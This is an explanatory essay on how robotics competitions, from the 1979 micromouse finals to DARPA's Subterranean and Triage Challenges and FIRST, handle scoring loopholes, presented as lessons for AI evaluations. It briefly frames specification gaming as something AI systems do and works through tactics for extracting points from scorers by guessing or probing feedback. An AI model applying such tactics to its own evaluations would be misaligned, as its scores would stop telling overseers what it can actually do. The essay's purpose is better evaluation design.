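# How robotics competitions write rules against loopholes, and what AI evaluations can learn from them

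## What counts as a loophole, and which contests are examined

In a robotics competition, teams build machines to carry out a set task under published rules, and judges or instruments score each performance. Engineering societies, government agencies, schools and television producers have run such events since the 1970s. The organizers want the score to reflect something they cannot measure directly, such as the ability to find a way across unknown ground, while the teams want a high score. If the rules allow an easier way to earn points than the organizers intended, a team will eventually use it. People who test AI systems now have much the same problem.

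### The micromouse contests

In May 1977 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum announced a race for "micromice", small self-contained robots that had to get through a maze without help. *The amazing micromice* (IEEE Spectrum, 1979), the organizers' account, describes the aim as a "thinking mouse" that could solve a maze and avoid repeating its mistakes on later runs. The magazine received more than 6,000 entries. Fifteen mice turned up for the finals in New York in June 1979, and six of them solved the maze.

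The rules gave each mouse three passes, so that it could explore on the first two and take the best path on the last. They barred radio control and stepping or flying over the walls. The first trial, in California in 1978, rewarded the behavior the organizers wanted. Robinson (1978), in *Microcomputers*, reported that the fastest mouse, from three engineers at Battelle Northwest Laboratories, stored what it found at each junction and finished in 51.4 seconds. The only other mouse to finish simply followed the left wall and took 4 minutes 32.5 seconds.

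At the third trial, a Hewlett-Packard team entered Harvey Wallbanger, a fast machine with no electronic intelligence that followed the right-hand wall and finished the maze in 41 seconds. In response, the Battelle engineers built their own wall follower, the Moonlight Flash. They already had a mapping mouse, the Moonlight Special, and would also enter a faster version of it, the Moonlight Express. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The battle of the wall huggers* (1979), the Flash won the $1,000 grand prize with a first run of 30.04 seconds. The same engineers also won the prize for the smartest mouse with a different machine.

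The Flash's speed made up for its longer route. It had to cover 15.83 metres by following the right-hand wall of the finals maze, but it averaged about 53 centimetres a second. The Moonlight Express found the shortest path, which was 8 metres, but its best time was just over 30 seconds, an average of about 27 centimetres a second. Luck also helped the Flash, because a left-wall follower would have had to travel 30.05 metres, which takes about 57 seconds at the Flash's pace. IEEE Spectrum (1979) noted that the layout's bias towards right-wall followers was arbitrary, and every wall follower at the finals happened to use the right wall.

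Accounts differ on who won the $1,000 prize. New Scientist's *Mighty mouse robot Derby* (1979), published within days of the race, named the Moonlight Express as the winner and reported that the judges had ruled the wall follower ineligible for the prize. Spectrum gave the win to the wall follower, and its version deserves more weight because it ran the contest and wrote three months later. UKMARS's *History*, from the British micromouse society, and Birmingham City University's *Engineering news and events* also give the win to a wall follower, but both may simply repeat Spectrum.

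John Billingsley, an engineer at Portsmouth Polytechnic who organized the European contest that followed, remembered attempts to outlaw the wall follower. "But was that really playing the game?" he asked. In *Alternative robotics*, Billingsley (1985) blamed the rules and said the solution was to put the target at the centre of the maze and surround it with closed routes. A small maze shows why this works. The mouse starts at S and looks for G.

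```
+---+---+---+
|           |
+   +   +   +
|   | G |   |
+   +---+   +
|           |
+   +---+---+
| S |
+---+
```

Eight squares form a corridor around G, and G is open only at the top. A mouse that leaves S with its right side against the wall runs along the bottom, up the right side, across the top and down the left side back to S. A mouse that keeps its left side against the wall makes the same circuit in the other direction. Either way, the mouse passes the opening to G on the side away from the wall it is following, because the U-shaped wall around G touches no other wall.

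If G is closed off and an exit is cut through the outer wall at the right-hand end of the bottom corridor, the right-wall follower gets out after three squares of corridor and the left-wall follower after seven, because the exit is a gap in the wall they are both following. This was the American design. Moving the goal to the centre would not have been enough to stop wall followers, because one short wall joining the U to the outer wall would lead them to G. The closed loop of corridor around the U keeps them away from it. *On Micromice and the First European Micromouse Competition* (Caplinger, 1980) calls this loop a "moat".

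The change stopped the wall followers and, for a while, nearly all the other mice too. Nine mice came to the London finals in September 1980, and by Caplinger's count a mouse reached the centre only once in the whole contest, after its handlers had touched it. Four years later the European champion covered a shortest path of seventy squares in 27 seconds. The moat has lasted, and IEEE's *MicroMouse Competition Rules* (2020), for a regional student contest in the United States, still require a goal that a wall-hugging mouse cannot find.

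### Proxies, loopholes and pressure

Spectrum could not measure learning directly, so it timed runs. The time was a *proxy*, a measurement that stands in for the ability the organizer cares about. Every contest score is a proxy, and a poor one leaves room for loopholes.

A *loophole* is a way to score that the rules permit, or fail to forbid, and that bypasses what the organizers meant to test. An *exploit* is the use of a loophole by a team or an AI system. Spectrum admitted to "a loophole in the rules", meaning that purely mechanical mice could enter. A rule requiring a microprocessor would have excluded Harvey Wallbanger but not the winner, the Moonlight Flash, which carried one. The larger loophole was the exit in the outer wall, which no rule about electronics could have closed.

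AI researchers use *specification gaming* to mean satisfying a stated objective without achieving its purpose. The term is useful here because it doesn't depend on motive. A wall-following robot has no motive, and its builders may have gamed the objective knowingly or may only have noticed that simple machines were winning.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems are rewarded for raising it. At the first micromouse trial, ranking the mice by time gave the same order as ranking them by intelligence. Only two mice finished, so this is weak evidence, but the engineers had no obvious reason yet to doubt that time was a good measure of intelligence. By the finals a year later, the fastest mouse was one that did not learn from one run to the next.

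*Optimization pressure* had grown in between, meaning how hard competitors or training processes try to raise a score and how many attempts they make. The Battelle group had put about 500 hours of spare time into its first mouse, and the series of public trials let teams see what was beating them. With a $1,000 prize at stake, that pressure was modest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has since offered prizes in the millions, and its organizers have to expect competitors to search more thoroughly for easy points.

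### Cheating, exploiting and inventing

These can look alike to spectators, because in each case a team does something odd and wins, and its rivals complain. Cheating means breaking a rule. The 2020 student rules forbid a team to load a new program once the judges have revealed the maze, or to remove heavy sensors after the mapping run so that the mouse goes faster. A team that does either has cheated, whatever its robot can do. Breaking a rule need not defeat the contest's purpose. For example, a mouse a few millimetres over the size limit might still be the best maze-learner in the contest.

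An exploit follows the wording of the rules but not their purpose. Harvey Wallbanger is a clear example, and disqualifying it would have punished a team for reading the rules correctly. When organizers feel cheated by an exploit, the problem is usually in how they wrote the rules.

An unexpected innovation serves the contest's purpose in a way nobody foresaw. Many early robot mice failed at corners, where they had to stop and turn in a narrow passage. Thumper, the 1981 European champion, had swivelling wheels that let it change direction without rotating its body. That year's rules let builders choose how their mice moved, and a mouse that corners well is better at running mazes, which is what the organizers wanted on any reading.

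Whether a strategy is an exploit or an innovation depends on the contest's purpose, and people can disagree about that purpose. Art Boland, one of the Flash's designers, thought the real obstacle was physical: "The problem essentially boils down to one of control." There is good evidence for his view. The four mice that failed at the first trial did so because they could not manage right-angled turns, and an entrant in London told New Scientist's *Micromouse is a good mover but lacks breakthrough* (1980) that anybody could write a maze-solving program in a day. The Flash steered better than its rivals, with optical sensors that let it round corners without slowing down. If steering was the hard part, its win looks much less like a trick. But Spectrum had asked for a mouse that learns. That makes wall following an exploit, but only because the organizers had put their purpose on record. When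 organizers have not stated a purpose, a judge who calls a strategy an exploit is choosing the purpose after seeing the result.

### The contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supplies the largest group of cases. It held its Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, both desert races, to speed up the development of driverless vehicles for the armed forces. Nobody finished the first race, so the $1 million prize went unclaimed. Stanford University's car Stanley won $2 million in the second. DARPA's own officials judged both races.

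The 2007 Urban Challenge put the vehicles in traffic, where they had to merge, pass, park and negotiate intersections. According to DARPA, six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss crossed the line first after just over four hours. The judges also considered whether the vehicles had obeyed traffic law, and gave Boss the $2 million first prize.

The Robotics Challenge ran from 2012 to 2015 and was a response to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan. Robots faced eight disaster-response tasks, including driving a car, turning valves and walking over rubble. DARPA's judges scored the tasks and timed the runs. Team KAIST of South Korea won the $2 million top prize by completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes, according to the news report *Transforming robot crowned the winner of DARPA's Robotics Challenge*.

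In the Subterranean Challenge, or SubT (2018 to 2021), robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as backpacks, cellphones and manikins. According to DARPA's *SubT* page, a team earned one point for each object whose type it named correctly and whose position it reported to within five metres, and each team had a fixed number of reports. One preliminary round took place in an unfinished nuclear power plant (The Robot Report, *Team CoSTAR wins Urban Circuit of DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, 2020). The final offered up to $3.5 million for physical robots and $1.5 million for simulated ones. CERBERUS won among the physical teams, finding 23 of 40 objects (Robotics 24/7, *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*).

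The Triage Challenge, which opened in November 2023, asked drones and ground robots to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes courses that grew harder each year, with darkness and rough terrain in 2025. The final, in November 2026, simulated a tornado strike on an open-air market with 54 casualties. DARPA scored it with five weighted proxy measures. Locating casualties quickly and accurately counted for 25 percent, and the share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time counted for 20 percent. Under DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), the chief judge makes the final decisions on rules and scores. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026).

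RoboCup is an annual research competition that began in 1997 with robot soccer and later added leagues for rescue, household and industrial robots. Teams play for trophies and standing among researchers. Committees within each league write the rules, and referees apply them. *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Irving, 2026) covers a University of Texas soccer team at the 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea.

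FIRST, an American educational non-profit, has run the FIRST Robotics Competition for high-school students since 1992. It later added the FIRST Tech Challenge, which has smaller robots and younger entrants. Each season has a new game in which alliances of teams compete for awards and a place at the championship. Volunteer referees give rulings on the field. VEX, which began in the 2000s, works similarly, and its students build their robots largely from one manufacturer's parts.

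BattleBots, a televised tournament that started in 1999, is unlike the other contests examined here. Two remote-controlled machines fight for three minutes, and if neither disables the other, judges pick the winner.

### What the organizers are paying for

A research sponsor pays for evidence of an ability. DARPA wrote into the Triage rules that it wanted technology for a wide range of disasters "rather than single-purpose or specifically tailored solutions". A robot that wins by fitting one course too closely is therefore poor value for the sponsor, even if no one cheated, because it works only in that one place. The sponsor cares far less about where the hardware came from. RoboScout's winning entry included three Spot robots, a commercial model from Boston Dynamics, and the rules had already given new ways of detecting injury priority over new platforms.

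The same purchase would be cheating in the student micromouse contest, whose rules require teams to design and build the robot from scratch and expect each member to contribute significantly. A school or student league is meant to teach, and a bought robot teaches its owners little even if it performs very well. But building a wall follower teaches students something about sensors and steering, so a league can let the result stand and change the game the next year.

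The contests also differ in how much their rules need to protect fair play. In the Triage Challenge, no two teams work the same site at the same time, so a team has few chances to spoil a rival's run. FIRST and VEX put opposing alliances on one field, where a legal but mean-spirited tactic can ruin another school's season and drive away the families and volunteers the league depends on. Organizers with an audience also have to keep it interested. Billingsley's 1981 rules let the judges ask for a mouse to be retired early if its lack of progress had made it boring.

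## Choosing what earns points

Once organizers have chosen which ability to reward, they have to decide how to score it. The Subterranean Challenge shows the difficulties well because its formula was so simple. A team earned one point for each object it named correctly and located to within five metres. With a few assumptions, anyone can work out how many points a team could have earned by guessing.

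### One point per object

DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) listed ten types of object for the last round. A report earned points only if it gave both the right type and the right position.

The five-metre limit is strict for a robot deep underground. Teams had to report positions in DARPA's coordinates, which they took from markers at the entrance, and the effect of a small error in direction there grows with distance. One kilometre in, an error of 0.29 degrees puts a report five metres off. A competitor raised this problem in 2019, in an exchange that appears in DARPA's *Questions and Answers* (2021). A robot could therefore find and recognize an object but still fail to score. This happened once in the final to Team MARBLE, which came third, according to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023).

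DARPA let teams report an object again after a failed attempt, so that a robot could send a better position once it had improved its map. But the scoring server had no way to distinguish a better estimate from a second guess. Wrong reports lost no points, so the only downside of guessing was that the team had one fewer report left to send.

### The report cap

The server accepted about one request a second, according to DARPA's *Interface Control Document Systems Competition Final Event* (2021). At that rate a team could have sent 3,600 reports in an hour-long run, enough to cover a good part of the course with guesses, so DARPA needed a limit, or *report cap*. When a competitor asked in 2018 about penalties for false positives, DARPA replied that it might limit the number of scored reports, for example to twice the number of objects. By 2021 the cap was much tighter than that example, at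 25 reports for 20 objects in the preliminary runs and 45 for 40 in the prize run.

Accounts of the events in between disagree. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021), by one of the competing teams, says that teams had 40 reports for 20 objects and that this made brute force impossible. *NeBula* (2021), by another team, says they had 25. In early 2019 DARPA told a competitor that teams had enough reports to send both an early position and a refined one, which fits the larger number better. The first team also wrote that teams lost a point for repeating a report. The 2021 rules contain no such penalty, and a duplicate in the physical competition only used up one of the team's reports.

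The change from 80 reports to 45 matters most to a team that expects to find everything. To score all 40 points, a team that uses all its reports needs half of them to be right with a limit of 80, and 89 percent with a limit of 45. No team came close to 40, however, and the limit restricts a team less when it finds fewer objects. With 45 reports, a team that made 23 correct ones could also make 22 wrong ones without lowering its score, while a team that found only two objects could make 43, nearly twice as many.

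This did little harm, although it looks backwards. The weak team could hardly guess its way from 2 points to 23. Only the leaders' guesses could change who won the prize, and the cap restricted those most.

It is harder to say whether any team in the final ran out of reports. MARBLE reported 19 objects and scored 18 points, but the 19 leaves out false alarms and repeated attempts. More reports would not have helped MARBLE much anyway. Its robots never got near 15 of the 40 objects, and they saw another six that the team did not report. The human supervisor received information about three of those six but was too busy to notice it, and the robots could not send a message about the other three.

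The cap affected how teams worked. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes how an operator at CSIRO Data61, an Australian team, checked every detection before sending it. The robots had a low threshold for flagging objects and produced many false alarms, so the team wrote software to merge repeated sightings before they overwhelmed the operator. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the winning team's supervisor could reject a detection, change its type or choose between two estimates of its position. So the final score partly measured how well one person could sort good detections from bad ones under pressure. DARPA allowed a person to check detections, and a rescue team would probably want someone to do the same job.

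### What a guess was worth

Suppose a course has one object for every 100 metres of passage, spread evenly, and ten equally common types of object. Suppose too that the passage is narrow and the team knows where it runs. A reported position covers five metres of passage in each direction, so a blind guess has a one in ten chance of being close enough to an object and a one in ten chance of naming the right type. The guess is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 points, on average.

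At that rate, 43 spare reports are worth 0.43 points and 22 are worth 0.22. Those are small amounts, but an unused report is worth nothing once the run ends. Two teams tied on 23 points in the 2021 final. A team on that score with 22 reports left could send them all in under half a minute and would have about a 20 percent chance of gaining at least one point.

The estimate depends on its assumptions. A team usually does not know where the passages run in places its robots have not reached, so many of its guesses would land in solid rock. But it may be able to narrow down the types. Six of the ten came from particular earlier events, two each from the tunnel, urban and cave circuits. If DARPA had kept each pair to the matching part of the final course, only six types would have been likely in any one place, and a blind guess there would have been worth about 0.017.

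Guessing works far better when a robot has already found something. Suppose a camera shows a shape in the smoke, and the team knows its position to within five metres but not what it is. The team can try the ten types in turn, which would take 5.5 reports on average if all were equally likely. With 22 spare reports it could expect to score about four such objects, and with 43 nearly eight. In practice the picture would rule out most of the types, and a team that had narrowed the choice to two would need only 1.5 reports on average.

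A team can also guess an artifact's position when it already knows the type. The cell phones on the course broadcast a network name that began with "PhoneArtifact", so a team whose robot picked up the signal could identify the phone before locating it. If the phone lay somewhere along a 50-metre stretch of passage, five reports spaced ten metres apart would cover the stretch, and the team would need three on average.

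It is debatable whether either tactic is an exploit. Both follow the wording of the rules, and both begin with a real discovery. But DARPA wanted robots that could identify and locate objects, and in each case the scoring server does part of that work.

### The scorer as a source of answers

Trying types in turn worked well only because the server replied within a second, so a team could stop as soon as it scored and save its remaining reports. Without a reply, a team would have to send all ten types to be sure of the point, and each report would earn 0.1 points on average instead of about 0.18.

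The content of the server's reply mattered even more. In 2018 a competitor asked whether the server would reveal when a report had the right object type but the wrong position. In the final, DARPA's server returned only a score change of 1 or 0, with no reason for a failure. If it had also confirmed whether any object lay within range of the reported position, a blind guesser would have needed, on average, ten reports to hit an object and 4.5 more to find its type, or 14.5 reports per point instead of 100.

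| Strategy | Reports per point | Expected points from 22 spare reports | Expected points from 43 spare reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesses, right or wrong only | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blind guesses, if the server also confirmed positions | 14.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Trying types at known positions, no reply | 10 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Trying types at known positions, instant reply | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.8 |

The last two rows assume that the team has enough unidentified objects to work on.

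The scorer's replies had honest uses too. SubT's virtual competition allowed no human supervisor, so software had to choose which finds to report. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes one such program, which had more candidate objects than it was allowed to report. It dropped candidates near a successful report of the same type, since these were probably the same object, and candidates near failed reports of that type. It also stopped relying on any robot that had used up its own allowance of reports and had a poor record. The program learned from the scorer during the run, but mostly about which of its own robots were reliable. A real search party would learn the same thing more slowly, by checking the reported locations in person.

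DARPA was stricter about access to past scores. A virtual team asked to read the results of its earlier runs during a scored event so that it could choose between strategies and detect a complete failure. DARPA had no plan to allow this, and it withheld the scores of submitted entries until the submission window closed.

### Reports from unexplored places

The 2021 rules also let DARPA declare a report invalid if it came from a part of the course that the team's robots had not explored. Officials could check where the robots had been because teams had to send DARPA an updated map at least every ten seconds.

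MARBLE's results give a rough idea of the effect. Its robots came near 25 objects and MARBLE reported 19 of them, leaving about a quarter unreported. If a team could make blind guesses only in an area explored this thoroughly, each guess would earn about a quarter as many points on average, and the expected gain from 22 guesses would fall from 0.22 points to about 0.05.

A cap on reports could not have done this alone without hurting honest teams. To reduce the value of spare guesses to 0.05 points, DARPA would have had to cut the leaders' spare reports from 22 to about five, and they needed some of those for second attempts at real objects. The validity check removed the worst guesses without restricting these retries. It did not stop teams from trying one object type after another, because in those cases the robot had reached the object.

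### Ties and best runs

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points in the prize run. CERBERUS won on the first tie-breaker because it had made its last successful report slightly earlier, according to Robohub's *Team CERBERUS wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*. CSIRO took the second prize of $1 million. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) write in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that the team was "1 minute, 1 cm, or 1 extra artefact report" from first place. The "extra artefact report" may mean that CSIRO had reached the cap on reports, or only that one more find would have won.

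This tie-breaker depends only on when a team reports its last object. Suppose one team reports 22 objects in the first ten minutes and its last in minute 59, while another reports all 23 between minutes 50 and 58. The second team wins, although rescuers would have had most of the first team's information 40 minutes sooner. The 2019 Tunnel Circuit used a better measure, the average time of all valid reports, but only as the third tie-breaker (Robohub's *Exploring the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* lists all three). In the 2021 final, the third tie-breaker was how early a robot entered the course, which is an even poorer measure of the search.

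The cap encouraged operators to check each find carefully, but in a tie the checking time counted against the team, because DARPA recorded when a valid report arrived rather than when the robot made the detection. Both leading teams had a person reviewing detections, so it is impossible to tell from this alone which of them the timing rule hurt more.

Organizers also have to decide how to combine scores from several runs. In the Tunnel Circuit, each team made two runs on each of two courses and kept its better score from each course, which rewards risky methods. A team whose method is equally likely to score 0 or 10 averages 5 per run, but the better of its two scores averages 7.5, because it scores 10 at least once in three cases out of four. A team that always scores 5 gets 5. The virtual competition averaged a team's results over several courses and repeated runs, which removes the reward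 for inconsistency. The physical final rested on a single run, probably because an hour underground with eight teams is harder to repeat than a simulation. A single run leaves more to luck, though it does not favour risky methods on average.

### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty deals with guessing more directly than a cap. If SubT had deducted slightly more than 0.01 points for each wrong report, blind guesses would have lost points on average. Trying ten types in turn produces 4.5 wrong reports on average, so a penalty above about 0.22 points would have made that strategy lose points too. Even with a penalty of half a point, teams would still have gained on average by reporting objects they were unsure of, as long as the chance of being right was better than one in three.

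DARPA chose that figure for the Triage Challenge. The August 2026 rules divide the preliminary scoring among four courses called gates. In Gate 1, teams find and locate casualties. Every five seconds, the scorer takes the number found so far and subtracts half the number of false positives. The total over the run, divided by the highest total possible, becomes a score out of 100:

score = 100 × max(0, sum of (found − 0.5 × false) ÷ (casualties × intervals))

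In a 20-minute run with 20 casualties, a casualty found at the start is worth 5 points, and one found halfway through is worth 2.5. A false positive halfway through loses the team 1.25 points. Both amounts shrink at the same rate, so throughout the run a report breaks even when it has a one-in-three chance of being correct. Teams score more by reporting a good find early than by holding it back.

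The rules also prevent most second tries. DARPA accepts one report for each casualty in Gates 1 and 2, and a team cannot revise or withdraw it. In Gate 2, teams receive the casualties' locations and must choose one of five triage categories for each. If the categories were equally likely, a random guess would score an average of 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8, or −0.2 of a casualty. DARPA still caps the number of casualties a team may report but does not reveal the cap before the run, so a team cannot plan to use up its last few reports. The server's reply confirms receipt and gives the state of the run, and nothing in the rules indicates that it also shows whether the report was correct.

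The formula still has one gap. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a team whose false positives already outweigh its finds loses nothing by sending more. The hidden cap limits how many it can send.

Gates 3 and 4 use a different formula, which makes guessing attractive again. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct, wrong and missing answers. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a missing one, so a team that can't estimate a heart rate or breathing rate in Gate 4 loses nothing by making one up.

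Some made-up values would score quite well. An estimate of breathing rate counts as correct if it is within three breaths a minute of the true value, and resting adults usually take 12 to 20 breaths a minute. A team with no working sensor could send 16 for everybody and be right about any casualty breathing between 13 and 19 times a minute. To do well, it would also have to send a heart rate, which is harder to guess because the tolerance is five beats a minute and people vary more. To win the Gate 4 prize, a team must have the top score and get both rates right for at least three casualties. On a large course, a team that guessed could meet the second condition fairly easily. DARPA could remove the incentive to guess by scoring a wrong value lower than a missing one.

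The injury score in Gate 3 has the same form but works better. A team that reports an injury on a healthy part of the body adds a wrong answer without reducing the number of injuries it has missed, so its score falls. Suppose there are ten injuries and a team has identified six of them, for a score of 0.60. One more correct report would raise this to 0.70, and one report of an injury that is not there would lower it to 0.55, so a report raises the team's expected score if its chance of being right is above about 35 percent. As with the SubT cap, teams with higher scores have more reason to be careful. The break-even chance is only about 15 percent for a team with two correct reports, and a wrong guess does not lower the score of a team with none.

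The last rounds add human medics, and their scoring has another weak spot. DARPA gives credit for evacuation decisions about a casualty only if the team has also submitted alertness and vital signs, but it does not score those answers in these rounds. A team could meet the requirement as worded by submitting arbitrary values instead of measuring them. If the purpose is to make robots carry out a full assessment, the scorer has to check at least some of the values.

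The Triage rules handle ties better than SubT did. If two teams are tied after the qualifying gates, the team with the better combined score for rapid triage and detailed assessment ranks higher. This settles the tie on an ability DARPA wants and gives much less weight to a difference of a few seconds.

### Partial credit

SubT's all-or-nothing scoring suits a task that robots can already do some of the time. When most robots fail a task completely, nearly every team scores zero and the organizers learn little from the results. RoboCup@Home, the RoboCup league for household robots, has this problem. A robot there may have to understand a spoken request, drive to another room, find an object, grasp it and bring it back. The league awards points for separate parts of its tests, so a robot that finds the object but drops it still earns some points.

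Partial credit has its own loophole. If the early steps are easy and carry most of the points, a team can collect those points on every test without building a working arm. It might then outscore a team that attempts the whole task but sometimes fails at the start. Organizers can give more weight to the hard steps or withhold some credit until the robot finishes the task.

To choose what earns points, the league's organizers need to know which abilities teams already earn them for. They have published analyses that sort the available points by ability, such as navigation, speech recognition and handling objects, and compare how much of each the teams earned over several years. When teams earn nearly all the points for one ability, the organizers can make it harder or stop awarding points for it. When teams earn almost none, the organizers can see whether they tried and failed or went after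 easier points instead, which a ranking by total score would not show.

### When both sides gain by cooperating

In the contests described so far, a team that gamed the score did so alone. In 2010, FIRST ran a game called Breakaway, in which two alliances of three robots tried to put soccer balls into goals. To encourage close matches and discourage humiliating defeats, FIRST ranked teams by points that depended on both alliances' scores. Leaving penalties aside, each winning team received its alliance's score plus twice the losers' score, and each losing team received the winners' score.

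Suppose a contested match ends 5–3. The winners receive 5 + 2 × 3, or 11 ranking points, and the losers receive 5. Now suppose the alliances agree beforehand not to defend, and all six robots score for the same side. The score might reach 12–0, and both alliances would then receive 12 ranking points. Both would do better than in the contested match, and the side that agreed to lose would more than double its points.

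Even without an agreement between teams, an alliance that was sure to lose had reason to start scoring for its opponents. A ball in its own goal gave the winners two ranking points and the losers none, while a ball in the winners' goal gave each side one.

FIRST corrected the formula during the season by giving the winners five extra ranking points. In the example, the real match would now give 16 points to the winners and 5 to the losers, and the arranged match 17 and 12. Two evenly matched alliances could each expect an average of 10.5 points from a real match, up from 8. An alliance that agreed to lose would still get 12, so its advantage fell from 4 points to 1.5. The change gave alliances more reason to try to win, but an alliance with no hope of winning had as much reason as before to score for the other side. To remove that reason, FIRST would have had to stop giving losers points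 for their opponents' goals. For the 2011 season, it went back to ranking teams mainly by wins and ties.

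## Writing the rules: exact wording or stated intent

FIRST could fix Breakaway by changing a formula because the loophole was in the arithmetic. Organizers have to close most other loopholes with words. They can write a *literal rule*, which means what its words say and no more, or an *intent clause*, which lets judges penalize conduct that violates the purpose of the rules but not their wording. DARPA relied on stated intent for its first desert race. FIRST tells its teams to read the manual literally, although several of its rules leave much to the referee's judgment.

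### The vehicle DARPA did not want

In April 2003, eleven months before the race, DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* described an extremely large vehicle that the agency did not want to win, one that would travel in a straight line between two points and climb over or break through everything in its way. A builder could reasonably have considered one, because DARPA set no limit on size, weight or engine power. But DARPA wanted military vehicles that could find their own way across varied ground, and this machine would have shown very little of that ability.

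A separate clause banned designs that relied on brute force to crush, damage or push aside obstacles. The route alone would probably have stopped a huge vehicle, because its corridor could be as narrow as ten feet, DARPA would disqualify any vehicle that crossed the edge, and an underpass might be only ten feet wide and nine feet high. The brute-force clause mattered more for something like a nine-foot-wide armoured bulldozer, which could fit through every gap and push obstacles out of its way.

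DARPA also gave its chief judge the right to change the rules at any time. The possible reasons it listed included clarifying a point that an entrant had raised, admitting a promising approach that the rules had accidentally barred, and excluding approaches that "seek to win the prize without demonstrating the desired technical achievement". The chief judge could therefore change the rules to exclude a machine that fully complied with them.

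The earliest rules had much less of this. Team Overbot, one of the entrants, saved four versions of them, which its *Public document archive* dates from late 2002 to April 2003.

| Version | What vehicles had to do | Definition of a ground vehicle | Designs ruled out in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2002 | Finish as fast as possible | Leaves the ground only for jumps of under 5 seconds | No example given |
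| 14 February 2003 | Show intelligent autonomous behavior and finish as quickly as possible | Leaves the ground only for jumps of under 30 seconds | No example given |
| 24 February 2003 | Navigate intelligently from point to point | Moves and steers principally by contact with the ground | The huge vehicle; brute force |
| April 2003 | Navigate intelligently from point to point | Moves and steers principally by traction with the ground | The huge vehicle; brute force; by later rule change, anything that wins without showing the desired ability |

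Under the first version of the rules, DARPA could revise them only for safety or efficient operation. By late February, DARPA could also base its decisions on fairness, legal compliance and the goals of the challenge.

DARPA's definition of a ground vehicle shows how a numerical limit can create a loophole. On level ground, a vehicle that leaves a ramp has to rise about 31 metres to stay up for five seconds, and about 1,100 metres to stay up for thirty. No truck needed to stay up that long, but an aircraft could. Under the limit DARPA published on 14 February, an aircraft flying at 60 miles an hour and touching down every 29 seconds would have met the definition while covering almost half a mile between touches. Ten days later, DARPA had removed the number. "Principally" is a vaguer word, but the builder of a hopping aircraft could not use it to argue that the aircraft qualified.

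Other clauses became more exact over the same weeks. The late February draft accepted only untethered vehicles and banned sub-vehicles. The April rules allowed a vehicle to carry a tethered balloon or kite that moved only with the wind and the vehicle's motion, and they required bright paint on anything designed to rise more than ten feet, so helicopter pilots would see it. DARPA said it had revised the rules after feedback from many potential entrants, and it seems likely that someone had asked about putting a sensor on a balloon. DARPA could write exact rules for designs it had heard of, but it had to rely on the purpose of the race to judge designs nobody had mentioned.

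### How literal FIRST's manual is

FIRST (2026) takes the opposite position, stating in the introduction to its game manual that the text "means exactly, and only, what it says". It asks readers not to guess at its intent or rely on past seasons' rules, and says the manual contains no hidden requirements. The manual's blue boxes explain the reasoning behind a rule or suggest good practice, but they are not binding, and the rule applies if the two conflict. The rules also take precedence over their informal headlines, such as "Don't catch fuel", and over FIRST's published answers to teams' questions.

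FIRST has good reason to want this, because it expected about 3,700 teams and nearly 200 events in 2026, with volunteers refereeing. A team needs to know that a robot built for an event in one state will also be legal in another.

The rules for play again require judgment. In the 2026 game, robots shoot balls, called fuel, into a hub, which then releases them onto the field. Robots may not catch the balls as they come out. A violation gives the opponents 5 points. If the violation is "strategic", the opponents get 15 points and the offending team gets a warning. One of FIRST's examples of a strategic violation is a robot parking under the hub to collect a large quantity of balls. To apply the rule, a referee has to decide why the robot was there.

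FIRST needs the word because it generally counts an unbroken stream of balls as one violation, however many the robot catches. At 5 points per violation, the penalty would be 5 points for thirty balls in a single stream and 15 for thirty balls in three bursts, so a team that meant to cheat would do best to stay put and keep the stream going. FIRST warns that exploiting the definition this way will probably fall under rule G211, which prohibits egregious behavior "beyond what is listed in the rules".

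G211 works as an intent clause, though it isn't labeled as one, and even someone who reads the rules literally has to accept it because it is part of the manual. Another rule bans strategies clearly aimed at forcing opponents into a violation, unless they are part of standard play. Even the manual's measurements leave some room for judgment. FIRST defines "momentary" as fewer than approximately three seconds, and it does not intend referees to count the seconds.

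The 2026 rules still leave part of the Breakaway problem open to interpretation. They forbid a team to play below its ability because a team outside its alliance has encouraged it to, which would cover the arranged 12–0 match. They also forbid a team to lose on purpose to lower its own ranking or manipulate the rankings of others. It is less clear whether they forbid an alliance to decide by itself to score for its opponents in order to *raise* its own ranking. A strict reader could say that the rule does not include this case, and a referee could reply that one team's rise always changes the rankings of the others.

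### Intent clauses and the duty to ask

In the Subterranean Challenge, DARPA reserved the right to disqualify a team that violated "either the rules or the intent of the rules". The clause ends a passage on prior knowledge, meaning information about the course that a team gains before its scored run. DARPA said there that it wanted technology for exploring unknown underground places, but that it did not expressly prohibit using knowledge from earlier runs. A team that loaded a map from its last run would therefore have broken no rule but might have violated the intent. DARPA also told teams that they were much more likely to succeed if their methods fitted its goals, and it planned to make old knowledge less useful, partly by changing the course between runs.

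Combat-robot organizers have another reason to dislike clever readings of the rules, because an unfamiliar weapon can injure someone. SPARC (2025), whose standard rules organizers adapt for their own events, asks builders with a borderline design to contact the event first. It warns that "surprising the event staff with your brilliant exploitation of a loophole" may get a robot disqualified before it competes.

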